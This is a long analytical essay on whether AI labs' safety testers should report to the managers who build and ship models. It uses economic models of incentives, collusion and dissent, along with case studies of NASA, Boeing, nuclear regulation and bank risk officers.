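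*Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, a later paper by the same economists (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015), finds that a centralised company can sometimes adapt better to local conditions, even when its unit managers know more about them than headquarters does. In such cases, tougher competition can favour centralisation, which fits the labs' explanation of why they reorganise.

### A manager from one side

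The shared manager in the example is neutral, but labs usually promote someone from one of the teams. Suppose the lab lets the head of product make both choices and still judges him only by product's results. He sets both plans at 0 weeks, and the total loss is 64, all of it safety's. If he instead gives safety 40 per cent of the weight in his decisions, he chooses about 2.6 and 4.1 weeks, and the loss is 26.4, nearly as good as the neutral manager's result. In this example, the loss depends much more on the goals of the person in charge than on whether the teams share a manager.

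Alonso and colleagues also found that letting two units decide in turn is better than giving both decisions to one of them, because the unit that decides second keeps some control over its own work. A safety team that reports to a research or product executive may therefore be worse off than one that has to react to that executive's plans but can still make its own.

### When integration becomes the goal

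A manager can also be biased towards integration itself. Dessein, Garicano and Gertner (2010) modelled a company with two products and one manager who runs manufacturing for both. She looks for savings from standardising the products, but this makes each one less suited to its market and reduces revenue.

The company can pay the manager a share of the savings and a share of the revenue. If the two shares are equal, she standardises only when the company gains. But revenue rises and falls for many reasons she can't control, and if she is cautious, she wants extra pay for bearing that risk. The cheapest arrangement for the company is therefore to give her a share of the revenue that is smaller than her share of the savings. She then standardises too often, even under the best pay scheme the company can design.

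For example, a lab might ask an executive to replace the safety and security teams' testing tools with a single system. This would save 60 weeks of engineers' time a year, but the new system would suit neither team and would add 40 weeks of work a year for each. If her pay gives the teams' losses half the weight of her savings, she counts their 80 lost weeks as 40 and goes ahead, although the lab loses 20 weeks a year overall. A ratio of a half is plausible, because in one of the paper's numerical illustrations the best ratio lay between a half and three-fifths.

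The company could instead let each unit refuse a change. It could then safely offer the executive a large reward for savings, because any change would have to suit both units. But Dessein and colleagues point out that the company would lose changes that hurt one unit a little and help the other a lot. In a lab, a security team with a veto could block a shared tool that slightly slowed its own work, even if the tool let safety staff test twice as many models.

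Companies can also integrate too little. After AOL merged with Time Warner, the merged company hoped to sell advertising across all its divisions, but divisional executives thought they could get better deals alone. An advertising executive from outside the company told the Wall Street Journal that nobody in management had the power to make the divisions cooperate.

Dessein and colleagues predict that companies lose least by centralising work whose results are hard to measure, such as research, because they couldn't have tied pay closely to results anyway. The results of safety testing are also hard to measure, so this prediction supports putting safety teams under a shared manager.

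### When does a shared manager help?

A shared manager helps most when she hears the truth, answers for both sides and has time to look into the dispute.

A shared manager can check a good deal of what the teams tell her, unlike in the model of Alonso and colleagues, where nobody can check what the managers say. For example, she can have someone else repeat the tester's trials of the coding agent, so exaggerating the number of leaks would be pointless. Claims about how much harm the leak would do are much harder to check, so both teams can still slant those.

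Companies have had some success changing what managers answer for. Before 1918, General Motors paid the head of each division a share of that division's profits, regardless of what the whole company earned. Alonso and colleagues describe how it later tied bonuses to both division and company profits, and set up committees where divisional staff could exchange ideas without giving up their authority. Alfred Sloan, the company's president, thought the bonus plan had done almost as much as its system of coordination to make decentralisation work.

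British Petroleum did something similar in the 1990s, after it divided its exploration business into almost 50 units. It set up groups in which unit heads could advise each other, and promoted people partly for helping other units. Those who delivered excellent results without helping others could stay, but their careers usually stalled.

These are only two cases, one of them told largely by the man who ran the company. The economists knew of no statistical study that had tested their predictions. A lab also can't copy the General Motors plan directly. The car divisions all earned profits, so the company could give every manager a stake in the total. If a lab paid its testers from total profits, they would gain from the launches they are supposed to question. It would be safer not to tie the testers' pay to profits and to hold the shared manager accountable for serious flaws found after a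 launch.

Even an honest and fair-minded executive may not have enough time to study every dispute. Alonso and colleagues assume that she can read and understand every report without time or effort. If she can study two disputes a week properly and the teams bring her three, the backlog grows by one a week, and nearly four are waiting by the end of a 26-day release cycle. She will probably settle some of them after a quick look, or leave them undecided until the product launches.

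In the model, a manager who listens to neither side loses 100, no better than a company that fixed its choices in advance. With δ at 1, two completely selfish managers deciding separately lose only 50. A lab can reduce the risk that a shared manager won't listen by letting the teams settle smaller disputes themselves and sending the manager only those that could delay a launch or seriously harm someone.

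## What is lost when checkers report to builders?

OpenAI, Google and Meta have each put people who check models under managers who also build or sell them. Checkers are safety and security staff, and builders are research and product staff. This arrangement gives checkers earlier access to the work. The lab's losses are harder to see because they are mostly tests that nobody ran and findings that nobody passed on. Economists have modelled several ways this happens, most of which don't require dishonesty.

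### A manager with two jobs

A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will probably get better scores. But its pupils may also become less curious and write worse essays, because teachers spend less time on whatever isn't tested. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) develops this familiar complaint into a theory of pay and job design.

In their model, a worker draws on the same attention for every task, so an hour spent on one makes a further hour on any other more tiring. For a fixed salary, she will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how she divides it, so she divides it as her employer asks. If her employer pays a bonus for the one task it can measure, she puts all her attention into that task. If the job is worth nothing without the neglected task, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

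A hypothetical research executive is happy to work 50 hours a week for a fixed salary. The lab asks her to spend 30 hours on releasing models and 20 on finding their flaws, and she does. It then adds a bonus for each release. It can't add a matching bonus for safety, because nobody can count the accidents that good testing prevented. In the economic model, she now spends no time on safety. A real executive would probably still spend some because she cares about it, but she would shift time from safety to releases.

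Putting testers on fixed salaries doesn't keep release incentives from influencing their work if their manager gets a bonus for releases, because they will divide their week as she asks.

The lab could drop the bonus or split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can also divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. The employer does best by making only one worker responsible for each task, and by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. The worker with the measurable tasks gets stronger incentives and works harder.

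This result supports separate jobs more directly than separate chains of command, because both workers still have the same employer. To argue for separate chains, we have to apply it to the executives who manage the teams. Managing a team that ships models and managing a team that tests them are also two tasks, and a lab can measure shipping much more easily. An executive who does both faces the same problem as the teacher.

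Some work can't be split in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a factory worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Similarly, a researcher who chooses training data affects both how soon a model is ready and how safe it is. A separate tester may find flaws caused by careless choices, but she can't make the researcher more careful. If the lab also rewards builders strongly for speed, as the theory implies it should, the model may have more flaws.

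Strong rewards are less dangerous when the people who receive them also bear the later consequences. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where a franchisee paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the manager of an identical company-owned restaurant typically got no bonus. The franchisee would lose money if he ran the place down for a quick profit. A lab could imitate this by holding back part of an executive's bonus for several years and cancelling it if a serious flaw came to light. That would help with flaws that people eventually notice, but not with a catastrophe that no one survives.

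Dessein and colleagues predict that companies lose least by centralising work whose results are hard to measure. The theory is compatible with this prediction, despite the apparent conflict, as long as the shared manager's pay does not depend mainly on the half of her work that is easy to measure.

### Two advocates and one investigator

Courts hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, neither of whom has the job of being fair. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an economic reason for this arrangement, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restated their model compactly.

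In an AI lab, the decision might be whether to bring a launch forward, postpone it or keep the planned date. A serious flaw is a reason to postpone, and an impatient customer is a reason to hurry. If the lab learns of both, the two reasons cancel out and it keeps the planned date. Nobody can verify how hard an investigator looked for such reasons, so the lab can only tie her pay to the decision.

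Suppose each search takes $1,000 worth of effort and has a 30 per cent chance of finding something. The lab hires one neutral investigator and pays her a bonus if the date moves in either direction. One search gives her a 30 per cent chance of the bonus. A second search in the opposite direction raises this only to 42 per cent, because it may cancel the first finding. The bonus therefore has to be about $8,300 before the second search is worth her effort. On average, the lab pays her $3,500 for $2,000 worth of effort.

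Each of two advocates gets a bonus only if the decision goes her way. Her chance is 21 per cent, because she must find something and the other must find nothing. A bonus of about $4,800 is enough to get her to search, and the lab pays the two of them $2,000 on average, exactly what their effort cost. The advantage of using two advocates grows as searches become more likely to succeed. When each search has a 50 per cent chance of success, a second search doesn't improve the neutral investigator's chance of earning a bonus, so no bonus tied to the decision will persuade her to make both.

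A head of product who also manages the testers is in a worse position than this investigator. The investigator did not care whether the date moved earlier or later, but the head of product gains only from an early launch, so he has some reason to look for impatient customers and no reason to look for flaws.

The model leaves out professional pride, which makes many people search for evidence against their own interest. It also assumes that nobody can hide or forge evidence. An advocate in a real lab might do either, though her opponent would have good reason to catch her.

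Beniers and colleagues added that when two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other can no longer win and may stop looking. The lab can keep her searching by also paying her when the release date stays the same, but then she may collect the money without doing the work. It is cheaper to let one advocate finish and then base the other's reward on what the first one found. But two five-day searches then take ten days instead of five, which matters when release cycles are short.

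### Collusion without a bribe

A supervisor can also collude with the people she supervises. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modelled an organisation in which an owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The worker may gain by paying the supervisor to keep quiet. To prevent this, the owner has to make honesty worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for her silence. Tirole concluded that such collusion can greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the top.

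A product manager who will earn $50,000 from a launch can afford to offer a tester a lot to keep quiet. Inside a company, he would almost always offer favors rather than money. He might recommend her for a more interesting project or tell her that his team has a vacancy.

A checker who reports to the builder knows that he writes her annual review. Without any agreement between them, she may describe a leak in 3 trials out of 100 as "rare", or wait for more data until the launch has passed, even though he may sincerely believe that he welcomes bad news.

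In Tirole's model, the supervisor hides what she has found. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a deal in which she agrees in advance not to look. This is probably the greater danger in a lab, because a hidden result may survive in a log or a colleague's memory, but a test that was never run leaves no result. A manager who controls the testing budget can also prevent a test for respectable reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

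### How much suppression would cancel the benefit of early testing?

Whether these losses matter depends on how much checkers improve when they work closely with builders. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the two effects compare.

One model in ten has a serious flaw. Independent testers, who see a model when it is nearly finished, catch 80 per cent of the flaws, and the lab then holds the model back. So 2 per cent of all models ship with a flaw. Testers whom the builders bring in early catch 90 per cent, because they know the model better and have more time. But the builders suppress a share *s* of what they find. The share of all models that ship with a flaw is then

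0.10 × (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *s*))

| Share of findings suppressed (*s*) | Models that ship flawed, early testers under builders | Models that ship flawed, independent testers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 11% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

If the builders suppress nothing, integration halves the number of flawed launches. It does better than independent testing only if the share of findings they suppress, *s*, is below about 11 per cent, the point at which 0.9 × (1 − *s*) equals 0.8. If they suppress half the findings, 5.5 per cent of models ship flawed, nearly three times as many as with independent testers. Compared with independent testing, integration can lower the share of models that ship flawed by at most one percentage point, through earlier testing, but can raise it by as much as eight, through suppression.

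This case for independence assumes that the lab acts on everything the independent testers find. But some findings may arrive too late for the lab to fix the problem before an announced launch, and executives may read the report and launch anyway. If the lab fails to act on a quarter of the findings for either reason, the testers' effective detection rate falls from 80 per cent to 60, and 4 per cent of models ship flawed. Integration then does better unless the builders suppress more than a third of what the integrated testers find.

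Independent testers also depend on the builders for information, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Testers who can't see how the builders trained a model, or try earlier versions of it, may never reach 80 per cent. If independent testers catch only 45 per cent, the lab would be no worse off with early testers, even if the builders suppressed half of their findings.

The comparison between one chain of command and several depends on how much builders suppress checkers' warnings and how much a lab disregards independent checkers. Outsiders can't observe either, but the lab could roughly estimate both by planting known flaws in test models and counting how many warnings reach the person who approves launches.

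### How a checker changes what builders propose

The suppression example takes the builders' flaws as given, but a good checker may also change what the builders propose, because they know she might refuse it. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, analysed this effect in banks after the credit crisis. In their model, a trader chooses between two investments and a risk manager approves or refuses his choice. The trader shares in the gains but not in the losses, so he prefers the riskier investment.

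A product manager in the trader's place can propose an ambitious version of a coding agent or a modest one. Early tests favour the modest version, and such tests are right 70 per cent of the time. In the simplest case, the checker approves each version as often as she expects it to succeed, which is 70 per cent for the modest one and 30 per cent for the ambitious one. The manager earns something only if she approves his choice and it succeeds. The chance of both is 49 per cent for the modest version and 9 per cent for the ambitious one.

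He therefore proposes the modest version unless success with the ambitious one would be worth more than 5.4 times as much to him. If the lab approved everything, he would propose the ambitious version if success with it were worth 2.3 times as much. The checker may rarely have to refuse anything, because she mainly affects what he proposes.

Small changes in the checker's pay or the accuracy of her tests weaken her a great deal. If she gains twice as much from an ambitious success as from a modest one, roughly as she would if she shared in the builders' bonus, she approves the ambitious version 60 per cent of the time, and the builder needs only 2.7 times the reward to propose it. If her pay stays independent but her tests are right only 60 per cent of the time, he needs only about 2.3 times the reward. Tests for new dangers in AI models are often unreliable, so the checker's independence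 may be least effective against the dangers for which a lab most needs it.

Builders' pay also affects how well checking works. Landier and colleagues found that a risk manager fails more often as traders' rewards for big gains grow and as investments become riskier. This makes it harder to apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which favours strong rewards for builders once someone else has the job of checking. Their model assumes that the two workers don't try to influence each other. In a lab, a builder with a large bonus at stake will push harder against the checker and can offer more favours. For example, Landier and colleagues note that traders can offer lax risk managers career opportunities on the trading floor.

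As a remedy, they also suggest that a bank charge more of the risk manager's limited capital for an investment that goes against the evidence. A lab could give its checker a fixed allowance of approvals each year and count a launch that goes against the test results as several approvals. In the example, a modest extra deduction could cut the checker's approval of the ambitious version from 30 per cent to 10, and the builder would then need more than 16 times the reward to propose it. But the remedy also depends on good evidence, because the lab has to know which launches go against it.

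### The value and cost of disagreement

People who disagree with their manager can be useful even if they have no power to refuse anything. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a decision maker who chooses a project and an implementer who carries it out. If both like the same project, the decision maker can choose it whatever the evidence suggests, and the implementer will still work hard. If the implementer prefers another project, the decision maker needs good evidence to convince him that hers will succeed. She therefore pays more attention to the evidence, and her choices become more believable.

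The drawback of employing someone who disagrees with his boss is that he works less willingly on projects he dislikes. Landier and colleagues found that disagreement can be worthwhile despite this when uncertainty is high and information is useful. Both conditions seem to hold for decisions about releasing a new AI model. If a research executive hires only safety staff who share her optimism, her department will be happier, but she will also find it easier to ignore a bad test result.

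A new manager may not be able to avoid disagreement entirely, since she inherits people she didn't choose. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) counted senior executives who had joined a company before its current chief executive took office. They reported to him but didn't owe him their original jobs. Companies with a smaller share of such executives tended to be less profitable and to show more signs of slack management.

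The reporting line is evidently not the only source of independence, though the study can't easily rule out other explanations. A board may bring in a chief executive to rescue a failing company, and the new chief may replace most of the old team. Profits would then be low for reasons unrelated to dissent. If the study's explanation is right, a safety lead who was there before the research executive may object more freely than her replacement would.

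### Wrongly blocked launches

An independent checker may also object too readily, because delay does her no harm. This argument rests on her incentives, not on a count of real decisions. Suppose launching a flawed model does ten times as much harm as holding back a sound one. The lab should then block a launch whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A checker who is blamed for every flaw but never for a delay would block even at 1 per cent. A builder who bears all the harm from delay but only a tenth of the harm from a flaw would block only above 50 per cent.

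The risk manager in the banking model has some stake in the success of what she approves. Without that stake, she would refuse everything, because approval uses up her capital and brings her no benefit. Complete independence from the builders' results would therefore make her useless to the bank.

Counting wrongly blocked launches in the suppression example changes the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are flawed and 900 are sound, and that independent testers wrongly block 10 per cent of the sound ones, or 90, because they know the models less well and lose nothing by delay. The early testers raise false alarms about only 4 per cent of the sound models, or 36, and the builders suppress the same share of these false alarms as of the real findings.

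When half of all findings are suppressed, integration lets 55 flawed models through and wrongly blocks 18 sound ones, while the independent testers let 20 through and wrongly block 90. Independence therefore prevents 35 flawed launches but causes 72 more needless delays, so it is worthwhile only if a flawed launch does more than about twice as much harm as a needless delay.

| Harm from a flawed launch, compared with a wrongly blocked one | Integration does better if builders suppress less than |
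|---|---|
| Equal | Any share, even 100% |
| 3 times | 36% |
| 10 times | 18% |
| 100 times | 12% |

The lab should put the testers under the builders for an awkward chatbot, where a flaw does about as much harm as a delay. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, needless delays hardly affect the answer, and the limit returns to nearly 11 per cent. The same lab might therefore want different reporting lines for different dangers, although a single team often tests for both.

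The assumption that builders suppress real and false alarms equally is probably too harsh on some managers. A research executive who understands the model may dismiss mostly false alarms, as a good manager should. But to outsiders, her decisions look much like those of an executive who suppresses real ones, because in both cases testers objected and the launch went ahead.

A lab can also discourage weak objections without giving builders control over the checkers' careers. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui modelled rules for disagreement within an organisation and found that rules which demand reasoned argument and treat both sides evenly can preserve useful dissent while limiting the self-serving kind. For example, a lab could require a tester who wants to delay a launch to state how often the flaw occurs and what result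 would change her mind. The product manager would then have to answer with evidence about the flaw, not just the launch date.

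## Have independent safety lines worked in other industries?

Older industries offer better evidence than AI labs, where outsiders can't count the warnings that builders suppress or the warnings from independent checkers that executives ignore. Spaceflight, aircraft manufacturing, nuclear power and banking have all given some of their checkers separate managers, and after the worst disasters investigators could question the people involved and read their messages.

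An organisation can separate checkers from builders by giving the checkers a different manager, a budget the builders don't control, or the authority to stop work. Most of these reforms changed the manager first and left the budget, the authority to stop work, or both unchanged.

### The safety office NASA created after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before it noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the eve of the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, and nobody had thought to invite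 anyone from safety.

Many of the safety staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety and quality groups reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one spending a quarter of his time on it and the other a tenth.

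They also missed a pattern in their own data. Engineers found O-ring trouble in these joints on only one of the first nine shuttle flights. From the tenth flight to the 25th, which was Challenger's last, they found it on more than half of flights. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of quality, told the commission that the pattern "just jumps off the page at you" when the data is put together properly, and that his staff had the data but had not done this.

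The commission blamed both the reporting lines and cuts in staff, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Independent staff with no time to study the data would have missed the trend too. At least one weakness also came from the safety side. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centres to report many flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. Martin Raines, the head of safety at the Johnson Space Center, had proposed the change, and later said he wanted to streamline the system.

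The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. It wanted the office to be independent of the programmes, with enough staff and direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA replied that it had created the office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to lead it. Safety now had its own formal reporting line to the administrator.

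### The programmes kept the money

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the new safety office had worked in practice. Its head made policy and gave advice but had no direct authority over safety work at the space centres. Safety staff there still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked, and each programme decided how much safety work it needed.

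When a programme pays for safety engineers' time, it can reduce safety work without any manager silencing anyone. If money is short and it funds 30 engineers instead of the previous year's 40, a quarter of the analysis is no longer done. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, warned NASA in 1990 that this funding arrangement compromised the independence of its safety work. It added that most of NASA's safety managers believed central funding would solve the problem, but NASA had still not adopted it when Columbia was lost.

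The separate lines also converged on one division chief at Johnson, who held four roles and answered to the space center, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each flight he organised a safety review for headquarters, while also advising the programme on safety. The Columbia board concluded that NASA was asking him to independently assess his own activities.

The safety staff also lacked the means to do their own analysis, so more independence alone would not have been enough. They could approve the programme's conclusions or argue against them in a meeting with people who nearly always knew more. During Columbia's last flight, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for. The safety staff did not question this, and the board described them as largely silent throughout the flight.

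The board also found that the NASA engineers who studied the safety of the whole system were separated from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design, a problem usually blamed on independence. NASA's safety staff therefore depended on the programme for money but did not work closely enough with its designers to benefit from the connection.

NASA could learn very little about its reporting lines from a long run without accidents. In 1996 an advisory panel reviewed the agency's plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation, including safety work, to a single contractor, and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the safety organisation was not independent enough and that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. AI labs should be just as cautious about drawing conclusions from their own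 years without accidents.

### A separate authority over the rules

The Columbia board thought better procedures had serious limits, so it recommended a change of structure. It wanted NASA headquarters to fund the shuttle's safety staff and have direct authority over them. It also wanted headquarters to fund a new technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

This authority would write the technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly, meaning an event outside normal experience that needs investigation. The power to define anomalies is important because the right to refuse a launch is of little use to a checker if someone else decides which problems she should examine. Over 22 years, for example, NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

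The board took the idea largely from the US Navy. In SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding, a programme manager can relax a safety requirement only if the organisation that owns the requirement and another that verifies compliance both agree. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office, and they don't answer for cost or schedule. By 2003 that programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

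The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies whether US Air Force rockets are ready to launch, working from the design stage until after the flight. The board reported that 2.9 per cent of such launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. But the Air Force and the commercial companies may have flown different rockets on very different budgets. The board also chose organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, without looking for organisations that had equally independent checkers but bad records. Its comparison therefore probably makes independence look more effective than it is.

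After the Columbia accident, NASA set up independent engineering capacity and resumed shuttle flights in July 2005, according to btw.media. An outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. A large piece of foam came off again during the flight, and NASA grounded the shuttle again to redesign the tank.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia, the last in 2011, and lost no more crews. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so we can't tell from the safe flights whether the new authority made a difference.

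### Boeing's certifying staff

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets qualified employees of aircraft makers approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing has more than 1,000 of these employees, known as unit members. The law treats them as separate from Boeing while they do this work, although Boeing pays them. They have much more authority over decisions than most safety staff at an AI lab, since an aircraft may need a unit member's approval before Boeing can deliver it.

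In 2019 Boeing accepted a board committee's proposal that all engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The managers who ran the aircraft business would therefore no longer control the engineers' careers. Boeing also created a safety organisation that reported to both the chief engineer and a board committee. In 2021 it separated the administration of the unit members from the business units and the design engineers.

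Congress had ordered an expert review of these arrangements. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation against unit members, but still allowed retaliation through salaries and through the ranking that decided whom Boeing would temporarily lay off. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or gave them work they hadn't asked for.

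The change was also incomplete. Some engineers in the unit had almost no contact with their new supervisors and continued to report to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of her certification work. Boeing had no figures on whether the reforms were working when the panel asked for them.

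These findings suggest a simple way to check whether a lab's new reporting line has taken effect. A few months after the announcement, someone could ask the safety staff who wrote their last performance review, who approved their last equipment request, and whom they would call first about a serious flaw. If they still name their old manager, the new reporting line exists only on the organization chart.

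The panel also found a drawback to independence. Boeing had trained staff not to interfere with unit members, and some employees then became reluctant to discuss compliance with them at all. People could mistake a heated conversation between a unit member and an engineer seeking approval for interference. A lab that protects its testers in the same way may lose some of the early, informal advice that makes testers useful.

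Boeing's engineers could now report to the chief engineer, but the company did less to change the incentives of the executives who wanted aircraft delivered. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonus for 2022, though Boeing may have changed the formula later.

The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. But the FAA had also weakened the unit members' independence. Its employees described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team supervising them, without consulting either.

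### Pressure from outside the reporting line

Between September 2023 and February 2024, the FAA found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory and at a supplier's plant. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) describes one of the most serious. A unit member had concluded that a 737 MAX did not meet the required standards, and a Boeing employee pressed him to approve it anyway so the company could deliver it on schedule.

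That employee worked outside the unit, so giving the unit member a different manager couldn't have prevented the pressure, though it might have made it easier to resist. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for this and other violations, the most the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an inquiry into the company, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

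The best-known failure of that period is weaker evidence about the engineers' reporting line. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The engineers had reported to the chief engineer for more than four years by then, but the failure occurred in factory assembly, which the 2019 reform hardly changed.

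A later arrangement at Boeing comes closest to a fair test of in-house checkers. The FAA had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and it returned the work to Boeing.

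Both sets of inspectors checked the same kinds of aircraft during the same months, so differences between companies or periods can't explain the result. However, the announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA would be back the following week. The trial suggests that in-house checkers can do as well as outsiders when outsiders are watching closely, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do unwatched. The transport department's inspector general is reviewing the FAA's own supervision of Boeing and other manufacturers, according to airliners.de's *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

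### A legal requirement in nuclear power

Appendix B to part 50 of the US federal nuclear regulations sets rules for quality assurance, the work of checking that a plant is built and maintained correctly. Its first criterion requires the people who do this work to report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). They must also have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out.

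Suppose an inspector finds a bad weld in a cooling pipe, and repairing it would delay the plant's opening by a week. Under the criterion, the manager she reports to must be able to put the repair ahead of the opening date, and she must be able to return and check the repair.

The criterion allows different organisational structures as long as the checkers have the required authority and can reach the managers they need. Inspectors can therefore work every day beside the people building the plant. The criterion also requires enough freedom from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety, but not complete freedom from them.

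Appendix B's main advantage over a company's own policy is that someone outside the company reads the organisation chart. A company applying to operate a nuclear plant must explain to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) how its quality programme will meet Appendix B, as the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* sets out. The company must also control any later changes to the programme. OpenAI, by contrast, was able to put its safety teams under a new manager with a staff memo.

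It is hard to tell how much safer the rule has made nuclear plants, because it applies to all American plants and leaves none for comparison. It did not guarantee good work. In the early 1980s several plants under construction had severe quality problems, and the owners of one, Zimmer in Ohio, gave up on it as a nuclear plant when it was almost finished. The NRC studied such cases in a 1984 report to Congress, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, and mainly blamed utility managers who had failed to control their projects. These utilities were already subject to Appendix B, so requiring independent checkers had not made up for poor project management.

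An AI lab could adopt the criterion's wording, but its testers would have a harder job than the inspector. The inspector can compare the weld with a written specification, while the tester in the coding agent example might first have to persuade her colleagues that 3 leaks in 100 trials are too many. A reporting line free from schedule pressure lets her raise the problem, but she still needs a specification to judge it against.

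### What happened at banks with strong risk officers?

The studies of banks cover many organisations at once, unlike the accident investigations. A bank's chief risk officer, who leads its risk managers, may report to the chief executive, to another executive or directly to the board.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive and had a high salary relative to the chief executive's, or if the board's risk committee had an experienced member. One of the main outcomes they studied was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year.

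Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. The result on returns matters because managers often assume that strong risk oversight costs the company money. But the index measures the risk officer's standing more than her reporting line, so the results support giving risk officers seniority and good pay more directly than giving them a separate reporting line.

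*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks' share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as having many independent directors, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

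These findings favour independence, but cautious banks may simply be more likely to choose strong risk officers. In an invented example, half of all banks are cautious and lose 20 per cent of their value in a crisis, the other half are bold and lose 60 per cent, and risk officers have no effect on either. If 80 per cent of the cautious banks and 20 per cent of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, the average loss is 28 per cent at banks with a strong officer and 52 per cent at the rest. Strong officers would seem to have almost halved the losses.

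Ellul and Yerramilli could partly deal with this because they followed the same banks for years. If a bank's tail risk falls after its own score rises, a permanent difference in caution between banks can't be the reason. A new chief executive might still strengthen risk management and sell the riskiest loans in the same year, and the officer would get credit for both. The study of the reporting line also covers only one crisis, which began in one part of the economy. Risk officers who reported to the board might have done no better in a different kind of crisis.

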